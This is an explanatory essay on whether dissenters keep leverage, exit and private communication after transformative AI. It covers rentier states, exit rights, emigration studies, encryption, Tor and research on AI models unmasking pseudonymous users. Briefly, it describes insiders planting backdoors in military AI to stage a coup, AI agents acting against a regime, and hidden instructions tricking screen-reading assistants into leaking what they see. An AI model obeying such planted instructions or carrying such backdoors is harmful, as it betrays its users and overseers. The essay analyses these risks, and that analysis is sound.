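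People could lose the leverage their labour gives them without any ruler planning it. States would automate to keep up with rival states, and companies to keep up with competitors. The companies that gained would then have more money to influence policy. Owning capital might not replace the lost leverage for most people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is naturally spread across the population, since nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a small group can own most of the capital and an even smaller one can control AI services.

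Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. Labour-replacing AI would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. They compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state, which lives mainly on such resources, gains little revenue by building schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

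Rentier states come closest to testing the argument, and their record is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) counts Oman among the rentier states where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference between such states to how threatened their rulers felt, with those who feared revolt spending more on welfare.

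This supports the idea that rulers respond to incentives, but it also shows that a government that does not need its people's labour may still treat them well. However, a rich ruler can keep most people content and still silence the few who object. Sultan Qaboos gave Omanis hospitals and remained an autocrat, much as Bismarck paid for insurance and banned his opponents.

Drago and Laine also doubt that fear of revolt would survive advanced AI. Rulers who bought off the public could return to repression later, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones might make a successful uprising impossible. In the formal model in *Crisis without Collapse*, the elite concedes just enough to make revolution not worth attempting, so revolutions never happen, but the threat of one continuously shapes policy. By the same logic, an elite that faced no possible revolution would not need to concede anything.

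Norway is the main counterexample. It has put its oil money into a public fund worth over $300,000 per person, and it remains a strong democracy. But Norway had a stable democracy, capable courts and an active press before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the institutions in place when the wealth arrives.

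### Could the promise hold anyway?

Critics of this argument can point to several forces that might protect people who have lost their economic leverage.

Some rulers may care about other people, which would reduce G, their gain from silencing critics. Conscience moved many of the people who signed petitions against the slave trade, and Acemoglu and Robinson allow that changed values played a part in extending the vote. But a benevolent ruler who feels certain of what is good may regard dissent as harmful and become more eager to suppress it. A ruler's goodwill also protects dissenters only while that ruler stays in power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace decision-makers who refuse to hand human roles to AI, however good their reasons.

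Great wealth could also reduce G. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an EA Forum post, describes proposals in which AI makes everyone so rich that fighting over shares is no longer worth the risk. In the invented case above, if abundance cut G from 8 to 4, the promise would hold even with C at 0, because the powerful would gain 4 by breaking it and still lose 5. According to the post, these proposals assume that power remains spread widely enough that no single actor can impose outcomes, and that people care more about what they have than about their rank. But status and high office stay scarce however rich a society becomes, and critics often threaten a ruler's hold on office. People might also make a last scramble for position before the abundance arrives.

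Rivalry within the elite could raise p and L. One theory of the nineteenth-century reforms is that factions brought in new voters to help defeat their rivals. Automation could also make rulers less secure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders could plant hidden instructions or backdoors in military AI and use them to stage a coup. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run, since AI agents could act against the regime while the number of redundant and disaffected citizens grows. But a ruler who fears a coup may repress more, and whoever replaces that ruler will need the public just as little. Rivals protect dissenters when dissenters are useful to them, as new voters were to the nineteenth-century factions, but an automated faction might want only computing power.

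Where votes still count, AI may make it easier for elites to shape them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but doesn't know which policies it will want later. The elite spends least on persuasion by keeping the public almost evenly divided, so that a small push can produce a majority either way. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, this strategy becomes easier. When two elites compete, the one with a majority may instead try to build a consensus that locks in its advantage. Minority moral dissent could suffer in both cases, because elites could use it to keep the public divided or treat it as an obstacle to consensus.

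AI may also spread slowly enough for people to respond, in which case C would fall over decades. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the gains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual-disempowerment scenarios for combining steady human decline with uninterrupted AI progress. The objection has some force, because mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction that slows AI down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each part of society puts pressure on the others, so people who notice the problem may still fail to coordinate against it.

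Slow adoption would not restore C, but it would give people time to use it. *Token Taxes* argues for taxing AI while governments still have a reason to care about workers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests an arrangement that would give people economic leverage comparable to their present power to withhold labour. Timing matters because workers who expect automation resemble the poor in a year of unrest in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, strong now but likely to be weaker later. A promise of future tolerance would be worth little to them. They would do better to demand a share of control that a ruler would still find hard to take back after their labour has lost its value.

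## Can dissenters be guaranteed a way out?

A dissenter whose ruler breaks a promise of tolerance may still be able to leave. Many hopeful accounts of life after advanced AI depend on a guaranteed right of exit. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes "liberal pluralist" proposals that rely on exit for enforcement. If people can always leave someone else's utopia, humanity doesn't have to agree on which values are right.

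### Nozick, Kukathas and the Archipelago

The best-known proposal for guaranteeing a way out is the "framework for utopia" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A minimal state would protect everyone's rights and otherwise leave people free to found, join and quit communities of their own, which could be as strict or as strange as their members liked. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought human relations were too complex for anyone to design one ideal pattern of society, even if such a pattern existed.

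In Nozick's thought experiment, anyone can create a community by imagining it, and anyone inside can leave and create another. Members leave if they can find a better community that would accept them. Communities therefore compete for members, and each person can bargain for about as much as their presence is worth to the others. Nozick noted that this resembles a competitive market. That resemblance is a weakness after transformative AI, because a person whose work nobody needs may have little to offer a new community.

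The political theorist Chandran Kukathas takes a more permissive position in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He argues that groups may live by illiberal rules, and that no higher authority should reform them, as long as their members remain free to leave.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described how such a system might work in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community and social-justice activists another. A united government, UniGov, keeps an army to stop communities from invading one another and prevents harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions. It lets each community decide how much outside media to admit, but its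 most important task is to guarantee that people can leave their community.

Alexander tests the guarantee by imagining a girl in the Christian community who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket out. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov destroys the city. Every child must also take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital admits anyone who wants to come, and a group with enough support can get a ship to found a colony. Alexander expects some people to use a high-tax community's schools and then leave before paying for them, so he suggests an extra tax on those who do.

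### What makes an exit usable

Existing law only partly guarantees dissenters a way out. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the states that have joined it to respect a similar right to leave, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Neither document gives people a general right to enter another country. Refugee law forbids states from sending people back to persecution, but it doesn't help a dissenter who cannot reach a border, or whose neighbours merely make life unpleasant.

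Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, note that West Germany automatically admitted East Germans and made them citizens. Few dissenters elsewhere have had a prosperous state ready to admit them.

A dissenter also has to be able to afford the move. Suppose someone has $5,000 in savings and lives on a public dividend of $30,000 a year, all of which goes on living costs. Moving costs $20,000. If the dissenter keeps receiving the dividend abroad, the shortfall is $15,000. If the dividend ends when the dissenter leaves, they also need $30,000 to live on, so the shortfall in the first year is $45,000. Each later year without an income adds another $30,000.

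Alexander's free ticket would remove the moving cost, but a dissenter who lost the dividend would still be $25,000 short. A portable dividend also makes borrowing possible. The dissenter could repay a $15,000 loan over ten years at $1,500 a year plus interest. Payments would start at about 5% of income. Without the dividend, a lender would have to rely on the dissenter finding work, which may not exist after transformative AI.

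Rules about property can make leaving just as hard. Hutterites are a Christian group who farm in colonies and own their property in common. A Canadian colony expelled two members who had joined another church, and the two men sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in 1970, upholding the group's religious autonomy. The men were free to live elsewhere, but without any of the wealth they had helped to build.

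People also need to know what life is like outside their community. Nozick recognized that communities might keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and he thought that children especially must somehow learn about them. Alexander's system allows a community to shut out foreign media but relies on one compulsory class to tell children about the alternatives. Parents could undo much of the class's effect by teaching their children to distrust it.

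### Members who cannot realistically leave

The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought defenders of exit had overlooked the people who most needed it. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that women in many traditional groups have more reason to leave than men and less chance of doing so. Their families may give them less schooling, marry them young and raise them to see themselves mainly as wives and mothers. A woman who leaves may lose both her relatives and her faith. Okin added that people who cannot credibly threaten to leave have less influence over how their group develops, so a formal right of exit may most benefit members who already have power.

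*Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) also objects that relying on exit leaves each vulnerable member to solve the problem alone, which may cause her further financial and emotional distress.

Kukathas holds that a choice can be free even when it requires great sacrifice. He also fears that an authority strong enough to reform every group's family life would be more dangerous than the groups. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, Parekh argues that making minorities reform themselves before they receive group rights would be impractical and counterproductive. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated, and whom critics misread by seeing only subordination. Another reply is that a state that has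 persecuted a group has little standing to impose reforms on it.

These replies are stronger objections to forcing a group to change than to helping people who want to leave it. A girl with an education, an income in her own name and a refuge she can reach without permission has a more realistic choice about whether to leave, and her community can keep its beliefs. But somebody has to provide those things, sometimes against the community's wishes.

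### Ramsahoye's grid

Even if everyone could leave, the variety of communities might not survive. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) asks what AI would do to Nozick's framework and describes four possible outcomes for civilization, depending on whether cultural integrity and permeability are high or low. Cultural integrity is a community's ability to pass its values on to newcomers and children. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

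| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity | Meta-dystopian enclosure: communities stay distinct, but nobody can leave them | Meta-utopian uplift: communities stay distinct while people and ideas move between them |
| Low integrity | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identity, and no outside influence arrives to revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the others |

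Between the corners, cultures compete for survival and supremacy. Ramsahoye thinks today's world is closer to enclosure than to uplift, because borders restrict movement and existing states own almost all the land where people might found new societies.

Takeover could happen in several ways. Some ideas might spread merely because they are good at spreading. A state with a decisive lead in AI might impose its culture by force, or use personalized propaganda to make people want it. People everywhere might also freely adopt one attractive vision of society and lose whatever it left out.

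The obvious way for a community to defend itself against a hostile culture is to close its borders and filter what comes in. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of the essay, argues that such barriers also trap the community's members, suppress dissent and cut it off from moral lessons it might learn elsewhere. Removing the barriers exposes it to takeover again. He calls this the symmetry problem. A compromise can work only if communities can defend themselves selectively, and Aggarwal treats whether they can as an open empirical question.

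A rule could at least let communities refuse immigrants and broadcasts while giving them no right to stop a member who asks about the outside world or wants to go there. Alexander's embassies work roughly like this. The distinction would be hard to maintain if AI screened every message, since a filter that blocks foreign propaganda could also block a letter from a cousin who had left.

The grid sorts scenarios but doesn't measure anything, and its two variables may not be independent, because a community that loses its young people through an open border will find it harder to pass on its values. Ramsahoye is right that outside influence can end local abuses. But the example given, the British East India Company's ban on burning widows in India, is awkward because the ban came from a conquering power, the kind of influence Ramsahoye wants to keep out.

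### The authority that nobody can leave

Guaranteeing dissenters a way out requires a higher authority that stops communities from trapping their members. *Mapping Positive Visions* calls this authority the "non-exitable enforcement layer". It upholds rights against every community, and nobody must be able to leave it, because a community that could withdraw from it could also withdraw from its duty to let members go.

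UniGov needs a lot of power to guarantee people a way out. It commands the army, collects taxes, teaches every child and decides what counts as coercion. Alexander imagines that both Christians and capitalists would be intensely patriotic about UniGov because it lets them stay different. But someone who morally objects to UniGov itself has nowhere to go, because every island belongs to it.

Federal enforcement in the United States once served slaveholders. Northern states had abolished slavery, so an opponent of it could live among people who agreed. But the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to return enslaved people who escaped to those states, and many fled on to Canada. If a worldwide authority enforced such a law, there would be no country outside its reach to flee to.

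*Mapping Positive Visions* argues that the problem probably isn't fatal, because liberals have long accepted a similar arrangement in the state. But people can leave a state, and no past state was overwhelmingly stronger than everyone it governed. The post adds that people already disagree about whether an intervention protects individuals or imposes outside values, for instance over religious schooling. AI could widen the gap in power between the authority and the communities it judges.

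Ramsahoye favours a democratic world federation, which has the same problem. The federation would respect each community's sovereignty but could intervene non-violently against regimes that trapped their members. If defences against expansionist cultures failed, Ramsahoye would exclude those cultures from the federation, and the essay also mentions "even elimination". An authority with that power could call almost any persuasive minority expansionist. A cautious federation might well have said this of the abolitionists, who wanted everyone to stop trading in slaves, including people who found nothing wrong with it.

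Limiting the authority to guaranteeing safe passage and enough money to live on would reduce the danger. Several independent bodies could each have the power to approve a departure, so that one refusal was not final. The authority would also need a way to revise its own rules, since permanent rules can be a form of lock-in. But a weak authority might be unable to free someone held by a well-armed community.

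### Minds that never want to leave, and homes among the stars

Exit rights protect badly treated people only if they want to leave. Ramsahoye suggests that AI might eventually let a state create members with values chosen in advance so that they would never want to leave. If these members were digital minds (minds that run as software), their makers might set their loyalties directly, and then nobody would leave even if the state allowed it.

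Alexander's compulsory class would be useless here, because it can only help pupils who might change their minds when they learn new facts. Banning all influence on new minds is impossible, since every upbringing shapes what people want. A more workable rule might require the makers of new minds to leave them able to reconsider their loyalties. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this rule, because a mind that had come to love its home might give the same answers as one that was unable to feel anything else.

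A digital mind that wanted to leave would need the owner of the computer it runs on to release it and the owner of another computer to accept it. The first owner might also keep a copy, so one version would leave while another stayed behind. *Mapping Positive Visions* says only that the meaning of exit becomes unclear in such cases.

Space might supply the empty islands of Alexander's story, unless early arrivals had already claimed everything worth having. The American frontier is a loose precedent. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), used "exit" for leaving and "voice" for trying to change things from within. He thought the frontier had helped give Americans a lasting preference for exit over "the messiness and heartbreak of voice". But people already lived on the land the settlers moved to, and a passage Hirschman quotes acknowledges the destruction of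 Indian tribes.

Interstellar distance would protect a colony from interference. Ramsahoye expects this to preserve diversity, but also to let local lock-ins persist for thousands of years. A message from the nearest star system would take a little over four years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there. A dissenter who left Earth after hearing good news from a colony there would arrive more than 46 years after the colonists sent their message, and so would anyone answering a call for help.

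### Does leaving weaken reform at home?

Dissenters who leave may save themselves without changing the practice they object to. If the British Quakers had all moved to Pennsylvania, the slave ships would have kept sailing. Hirschman argued in 1970 that exit can weaken protest, because the people most able to organize it may be the first to leave. But rulers may listen more carefully to people who could leave.

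East Germany experienced both effects. About 2.7 million people, or 15% of its 1949 population, left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The government then let out roughly 25,000 people a year, and from the 1970s it deliberately included opponents among them. Michel and colleagues call this a "targeted safety valve". Letting opponents leave cost less than paying them off or keeping them in prison, and it removed the people most likely to organize others.

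The policy's obvious flaw was that it rewarded opposition with permission to leave for the West. The government responded by punishing applicants first, so that only the most determined persisted. Some lost their jobs, and others went to prison. Michel and colleagues examined a random sample of 540 applicants' files from East Berlin, more than 20,000 pages in all. Active opponents were more likely than others to get permission to leave, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Leaving was easier for pensioners and harder for professionals. One official refused to let medical staff leave on the grounds that patients would suffer.

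In 1984 the government released tens of thousands of people it regarded as enemies or troublemakers. Some opposition groups lost so many members that they temporarily stopped functioning. But applications quadrupled, and the government had to tighten the policy again.

In 1989 the East German government lost control over who left. Hirschman revisited his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) and concluded that mass flight and demonstrations had together brought down the regime, although East Germans had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives. Even so, Michel and colleagues cite evidence that places with more emigration earlier in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. Exit seems to have helped the government as long as it could choose who left, and to have hurt it after that.

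Sweden offers evidence on what happens when almost anyone can leave. About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Emigrationen till Amerika och den svenska arbetarrörelsen*, studied how emigration affected politics in the nearly 2,400 municipalities that the emigrants left. A prosperous place might both send more emigrants and develop stronger political organizations, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they looked for a cause of emigration unrelated to politics.

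Unusual frosts ruined harvests in the 1860s, and nearly all emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö. More people left places that had suffered frost and lay near one of these ports. The effect lasted for decades. *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a 2016 draft of the study, attributes this partly to the prepaid tickets that emigrants sent home to their relatives. Karadja and Prawitz used the combination of frost and distance to the ports to predict emigration, while controlling for each separately. As a check, they repeated this with winter frosts, which shouldn't harm crops, and found no effect on emigration.

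Municipalities with more emigration later had stronger labour movements. Karadja and Prawitz estimate that doubling emigration from a typical municipality would have moved it from the middle of the range to the 90th percentile in membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party. A 10% increase in emigration added 1.2 percentage points to the left's vote share between 1911 and 1921. Municipalities with more emigration also had more strikers in the general strike of 1909 and spent more on poor relief. The difference in spending already existed in 1918, when rich taxpayers still had extra votes, so it probably reflects concessions by local elites as well as pressure from voters.

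The likely explanation is that people who could leave took more risks at home. Employers sacked and blacklisted union members, but a worker with relatives in America had somewhere else to go. Unions arranged English classes and helped members emigrate. Landowners worried about losing labourers, and others about losing army recruits. In 1913 a public commission recommended reforms to persuade people to stay, rather than restrictions on leaving.

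The result is disputed. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, argues that the study measured emigration badly, left out important controls and overstated its statistical certainty. After making corrections, Pettersson-Lidbom finds no relationship between emigration and politics. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), responding to an earlier version of the comment, say that their tests show no bias from measurement error and that the proposed controls remove much of the variation needed to detect an effect. The Swedish finding is suggestive, but it isn't enough on its own to establish the case for exit.

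Studies of other countries suggest the opposite. *The Politics of Exit* (Sellars, 2026) examines Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and also covers El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s. Rural people organized more and governments redistributed more land when emigration became harder, and both did less when it became easier. A University of Oxford summary explains that even people who could not leave became less willing to organize, because they expected their neighbours to go. Governments and landowners often tolerated emigration because it discouraged organizing.

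During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, Italian towns with more emigration had lower political participation and fewer votes for parties opposed to the status quo, according to *Does emigration delay political change?* (Anelli and Peri, 2017). *Emigration and Political Contestation* reports that emigration reduces political violence at home by giving aggrieved people a way out. The effect may change with time. A summary by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies says that emigrants to democracies eventually spread new norms that contribute to nonviolent movements in their home countries.

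These cases differ in many ways, but it seems to matter whether those in power wanted the emigrants to stay. Swedish landowners needed labourers, so the threat to leave gave workers leverage. Mexican landowners and East German officials were often glad to see potential organizers go.

### Would the guarantee survive automation?

Exit has put pressure on rulers mainly because people took their work, taxes and military service with them. A government that relied on machines instead would lose little when people left, so exit would do badly on the enforcement test. Such a government might readily let people leave, as East Germany did with pensioners, and use emigration to get rid of its critics.

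Finding a country that would admit them could then become the dissenters' main difficulty. The United States admitted Swedes freely and offered settlers land when it had plenty of work for them. The government of a country that didn't need foreign workers would see each arrival mostly as another person to support. At $30,000 per person a year, supporting a million dissenters would cost $30 billion a year. A society made rich by AI could easily afford that, but its voters or rulers might not want to pay.

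Rivalry between states has sometimes given one a reason to help another's dissenters leave. West Germany paid ransoms for East German political prisoners, and a US law of 1974 tied trade with communist countries to freer emigration. Such pressure works only on a government that wants something from abroad. About 82% of autocracies still restrict exit without closing their borders completely, according to Michel and colleagues. People who do leave may still be pursued, and Freedom House recorded 735 cases of governments doing this between 2014 and 2021.

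If one state or company came to dominate the world, no rival could offer dissenters refuge or punish it for stopping them from leaving. The right to leave would then last only as long as the dominant power chose to allow it. While power is still divided, people could make that right more secure by arranging income that no single government can stop, such as a dividend from a fund that several countries hold jointly. States could also sign agreements to admit one another's dissenters while they still have reasons to bargain. Both measures could protect a person from a tyrant at home, but only if someone outside the tyrant's control still held the money and the territory.

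## Can dissenters still communicate privately?

Dissenters who can't leave, or who stay to change things, need to talk to one another without the people in power listening. The abolitionists of Liverpool did this by meeting as a literary society. Governments at the time opened private letters, but they could read only as many as their clerks had time for, a limit that AI removes.

A dissenter may have four different things to hide:

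- *Content* is the words, pictures or sound in a message.
- *Metadata* is data about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and from where.
- *Identity* is the real person behind an account or pseudonym.
- *Activity on the device* is whatever someone types, reads or stores on a phone or computer, before a message leaves it or after one arrives.

Most privacy tools protect only one or two of these. Suppose a teacher uses an encrypted app to arrange banned meetings. The police can't read her messages, but if they learn that she contacts the same twelve people the night before every meeting, they can probably work out who attends.

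### What each tool hides

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. They must first agree on a secret key, even though someone may be watching everything they send. In the textbook version, both start from two public numbers, say 5 and 23. Ana's device picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 17. Ben's device does the same with its secret number, 3, and gets 10. They exchange the 17 and the 10 openly. Ana's device then raises 10 to the power 7, and Ben's raises 17 to the power 3. After dividing by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which is their key.

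An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10 must still work out one of the secret numbers. That is easy with numbers this small, but messaging apps have long used a related calculation with numbers about 77 digits long, which no publicly known method can reverse on an ordinary computer in a useful time. Ana's device scrambles each message with a key derived from the shared secret, the company's server passes the scrambled text along, and Ben's device unscrambles it. Good apps keep changing the key, so a thief who steals one key can read only a few messages.

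The company can still see which accounts exchange messages, and when, unless it designs the service to hide this. Both devices also hold readable copies. Ana has to be sure that the 10 came from Ben, because a dishonest operator of the server could send her a different number and read their messages. Careful users therefore compare a short code in person.

Relay networks hide who is connecting to what. Tor, the best known, is a free network of computers, called relays, that volunteers run in many countries. A user's software picks three relays and wraps each request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer. The operator of the first relay can see the user's network address but not the destination, the operator of the middle relay can see only the two neighbouring relays, and the operator of the last relay can see the destination but not the user. If the website doesn't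 use encryption of its own, the last operator can also read the content.

Anyone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection may link them by matching the timing and volume of the traffic. Tor also gives less protection when few other people use it. In 2013 a Harvard student used it to email a hoax bomb threat. Investigators checked who had been using Tor on the university's network and questioned him, and he confessed. Dissenters would be as easy to find in a country where hardly anyone else used Tor.

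Many people now ask AI systems to draft, translate or search their messages, and an ordinary AI service receives the text in readable form. A model running on the user's own device keeps the text there, but phones can run only fairly small models. Larger models can run on sealed hardware in a data centre. The chip first sends the user's device a signed statement identifying the exact software it is running. If the statement matches a version that outsiders can inspect, the device encrypts the request so that only that chip can read it. The chip processes the request in protected memory, returns the answer and deletes the request. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built systems of this kind.

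Users of sealed hardware have to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025 several academic teams extracted secrets from such chips by attaching cheap equipment to the computer's memory. This weakness matters a good deal if the ruler owns the data centre, but little if the owner is a company guarding its reputation.

| Tool | Content | Metadata | Identity | Activity on the device |
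|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Hidden in transit | Mostly visible to the service | Visible if the account needs a phone number | Exposed |
| Relay network | Hidden only if the user or website also encrypts it | Hidden unless someone watches both ends | Network address hidden, but not clues in the writing | Exposed |
| AI on the device | Stays on the device | No outside request to record | Stays on the device | Exposed |
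| AI in sealed hardware | Hidden from the operator while the seal holds | Operator can see that a request arrived | Depends on how users log in | Exposed |

Metadata can also reveal a person's identity. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four time-stamped locations were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records. Other researchers identified members of a social network using only the pattern of their connections.

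### Who is behind the pseudonym?

Encryption suits people who already know one another, but a minority that wants to persuade strangers has to publish, and many people do so under a pseudonym. Pseudonyms have been fairly safe because unmasking someone took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do the same work cheaply.

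The two reported measures are precision and recall. Suppose that 100 anonymous accounts each belong to someone on a list, and a program names owners for only 50 of them and gets 45 right. Its precision is the share of its answers that are right, which is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its recall is the share of all the accounts that it correctly unmasked, which is 45 out of 100, or 45%. A program can usually raise its precision by guessing less often, but this lowers its recall.

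The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they built three sets of matched profiles:

- They took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, a professional networking site, whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and tried to match the two.
- They split the comment histories of 5,000 users of Reddit, a large discussion site, into an earlier and a later part at least a year apart.
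- They separated what 9,781 Reddit users had written in the main film forum from what they had written in smaller ones, and used only their opinions of films.

| Profiles to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | about 89,000 | 55% | 0.1% |
| Earlier and later Reddit comments | 10,000 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | near 0% |

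LinkedIn profiles were easier to match to Hacker News accounts when there were fewer accounts to choose from. Recall was 82% with 100 accounts and 68% with 1,000, and the researchers project about 45% with a million. People who wrote more were also much easier to find. In the film forums, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

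In a separate test, an AI agent with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a government could try 10,000 accounts for at most $40,000. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some personal details removed, though nobody could fully confirm those matches.

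These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link their forum account to their CV aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such users may reveal more than people who are. Two halves of one person's history are also more alike than a public account and a secret one. In the main tests every account had a match in the pool, which a real investigator couldn't assume. When the researchers relaxed that assumption on the Reddit histories, the program could still find about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. Earlier work found that language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

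However, the researchers used models from late 2025, and newer ones are more capable. A government also may not need 90% precision. A court shouldn't convict on evidence that is wrong one time in ten, but a ruler can frighten critics even while punishing some of the wrong people.

Websites could make it harder to copy posts in bulk, and AI companies could refuse requests to unmask people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would achieve much, because unmasking someone can be split into ordinary tasks such as summarizing and searching. A government also wouldn't need a company's permission if it ran an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and use. Writers could have AI remove personal details from their posts, but some clues would remain. For example, a nurse can't explain her objection to what her hospital does without revealing that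 she knows the hospital.

### What if the mathematics fails?

Encryption has been unusual among protections for dissent because a government could not undo it simply by spending more. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics rather than in anyone's software. The companies told the US government about the flaws but have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

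*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery after the centre's American partner had briefed it. He said it was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. He saw no immediate threat and told people not to worry about their bank accounts, because he expected the problem to remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for dissenters, who may be hiding from a national security agency.

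The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers that could one day solve the problems behind older encryption. The US standards agency NIST has published standards based on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect those standards. Both companies plan to switch their systems by mid-2027, several years early. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible. Britain still wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Martin, and ordinary users will get it through automatic updates.

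Updates can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Intelligence agencies can store scrambled traffic and hope to read it later. In the small example, an eavesdropper who had kept the 17 and the 10 could recover the key years later, once someone found a way to work out the secret numbers. Frequent key changes wouldn't help, because the eavesdropper could break each exchange in turn. Nobody outside a small circle knows whether the new weaknesses allow this for any messaging app. But a person who criticized the government privately in 2020 has to consider who might be governing when those messages become readable.

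The replacements may have flaws too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also improved an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. In the week of the British announcement, Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. Whitehouse called the discovery that worried him "not in the same ballpark".

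The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is hopeful. He thinks this is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new cryptographic methods and those that survive AI attacks will deserve more trust. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems behind cryptography at once. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green also explains that anyone can check some attacks by running the code, but subtler ones need human experts even when a computer has checked the proof.

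This process protects dissenters only if the people who find flaws report them. Anthropic and OpenAI reported what they found, though to a government first. A state that found a similar flaw with its own AI could keep it secret and read its critics' messages for years. Some messaging apps reduce this risk by combining an older encryption method with a post-quantum one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Dissenters can also keep the most dangerous names and plans out of electronic messages, so that breaking the encryption would not expose them.

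### AI that reads the screen

Encryption protects a message between two devices, but not on the screens where people read and write it. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that AI can search them. Security researchers objected, and Microsoft delayed the feature and made it optional. The messaging app Signal later began blocking such screenshots by default on Windows.

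AI assistants that answer messages or book travel need to see what their owners are doing. If the assistant sends the screen's contents to an ordinary server, the company running that server can read conversations that the messaging company can't. Outsiders may also be able to read them, because a web page or message can contain hidden instructions that trick the assistant into passing on what it sees. Processing everything on the device avoids the server but still leaves a record that anyone who takes the device can search.

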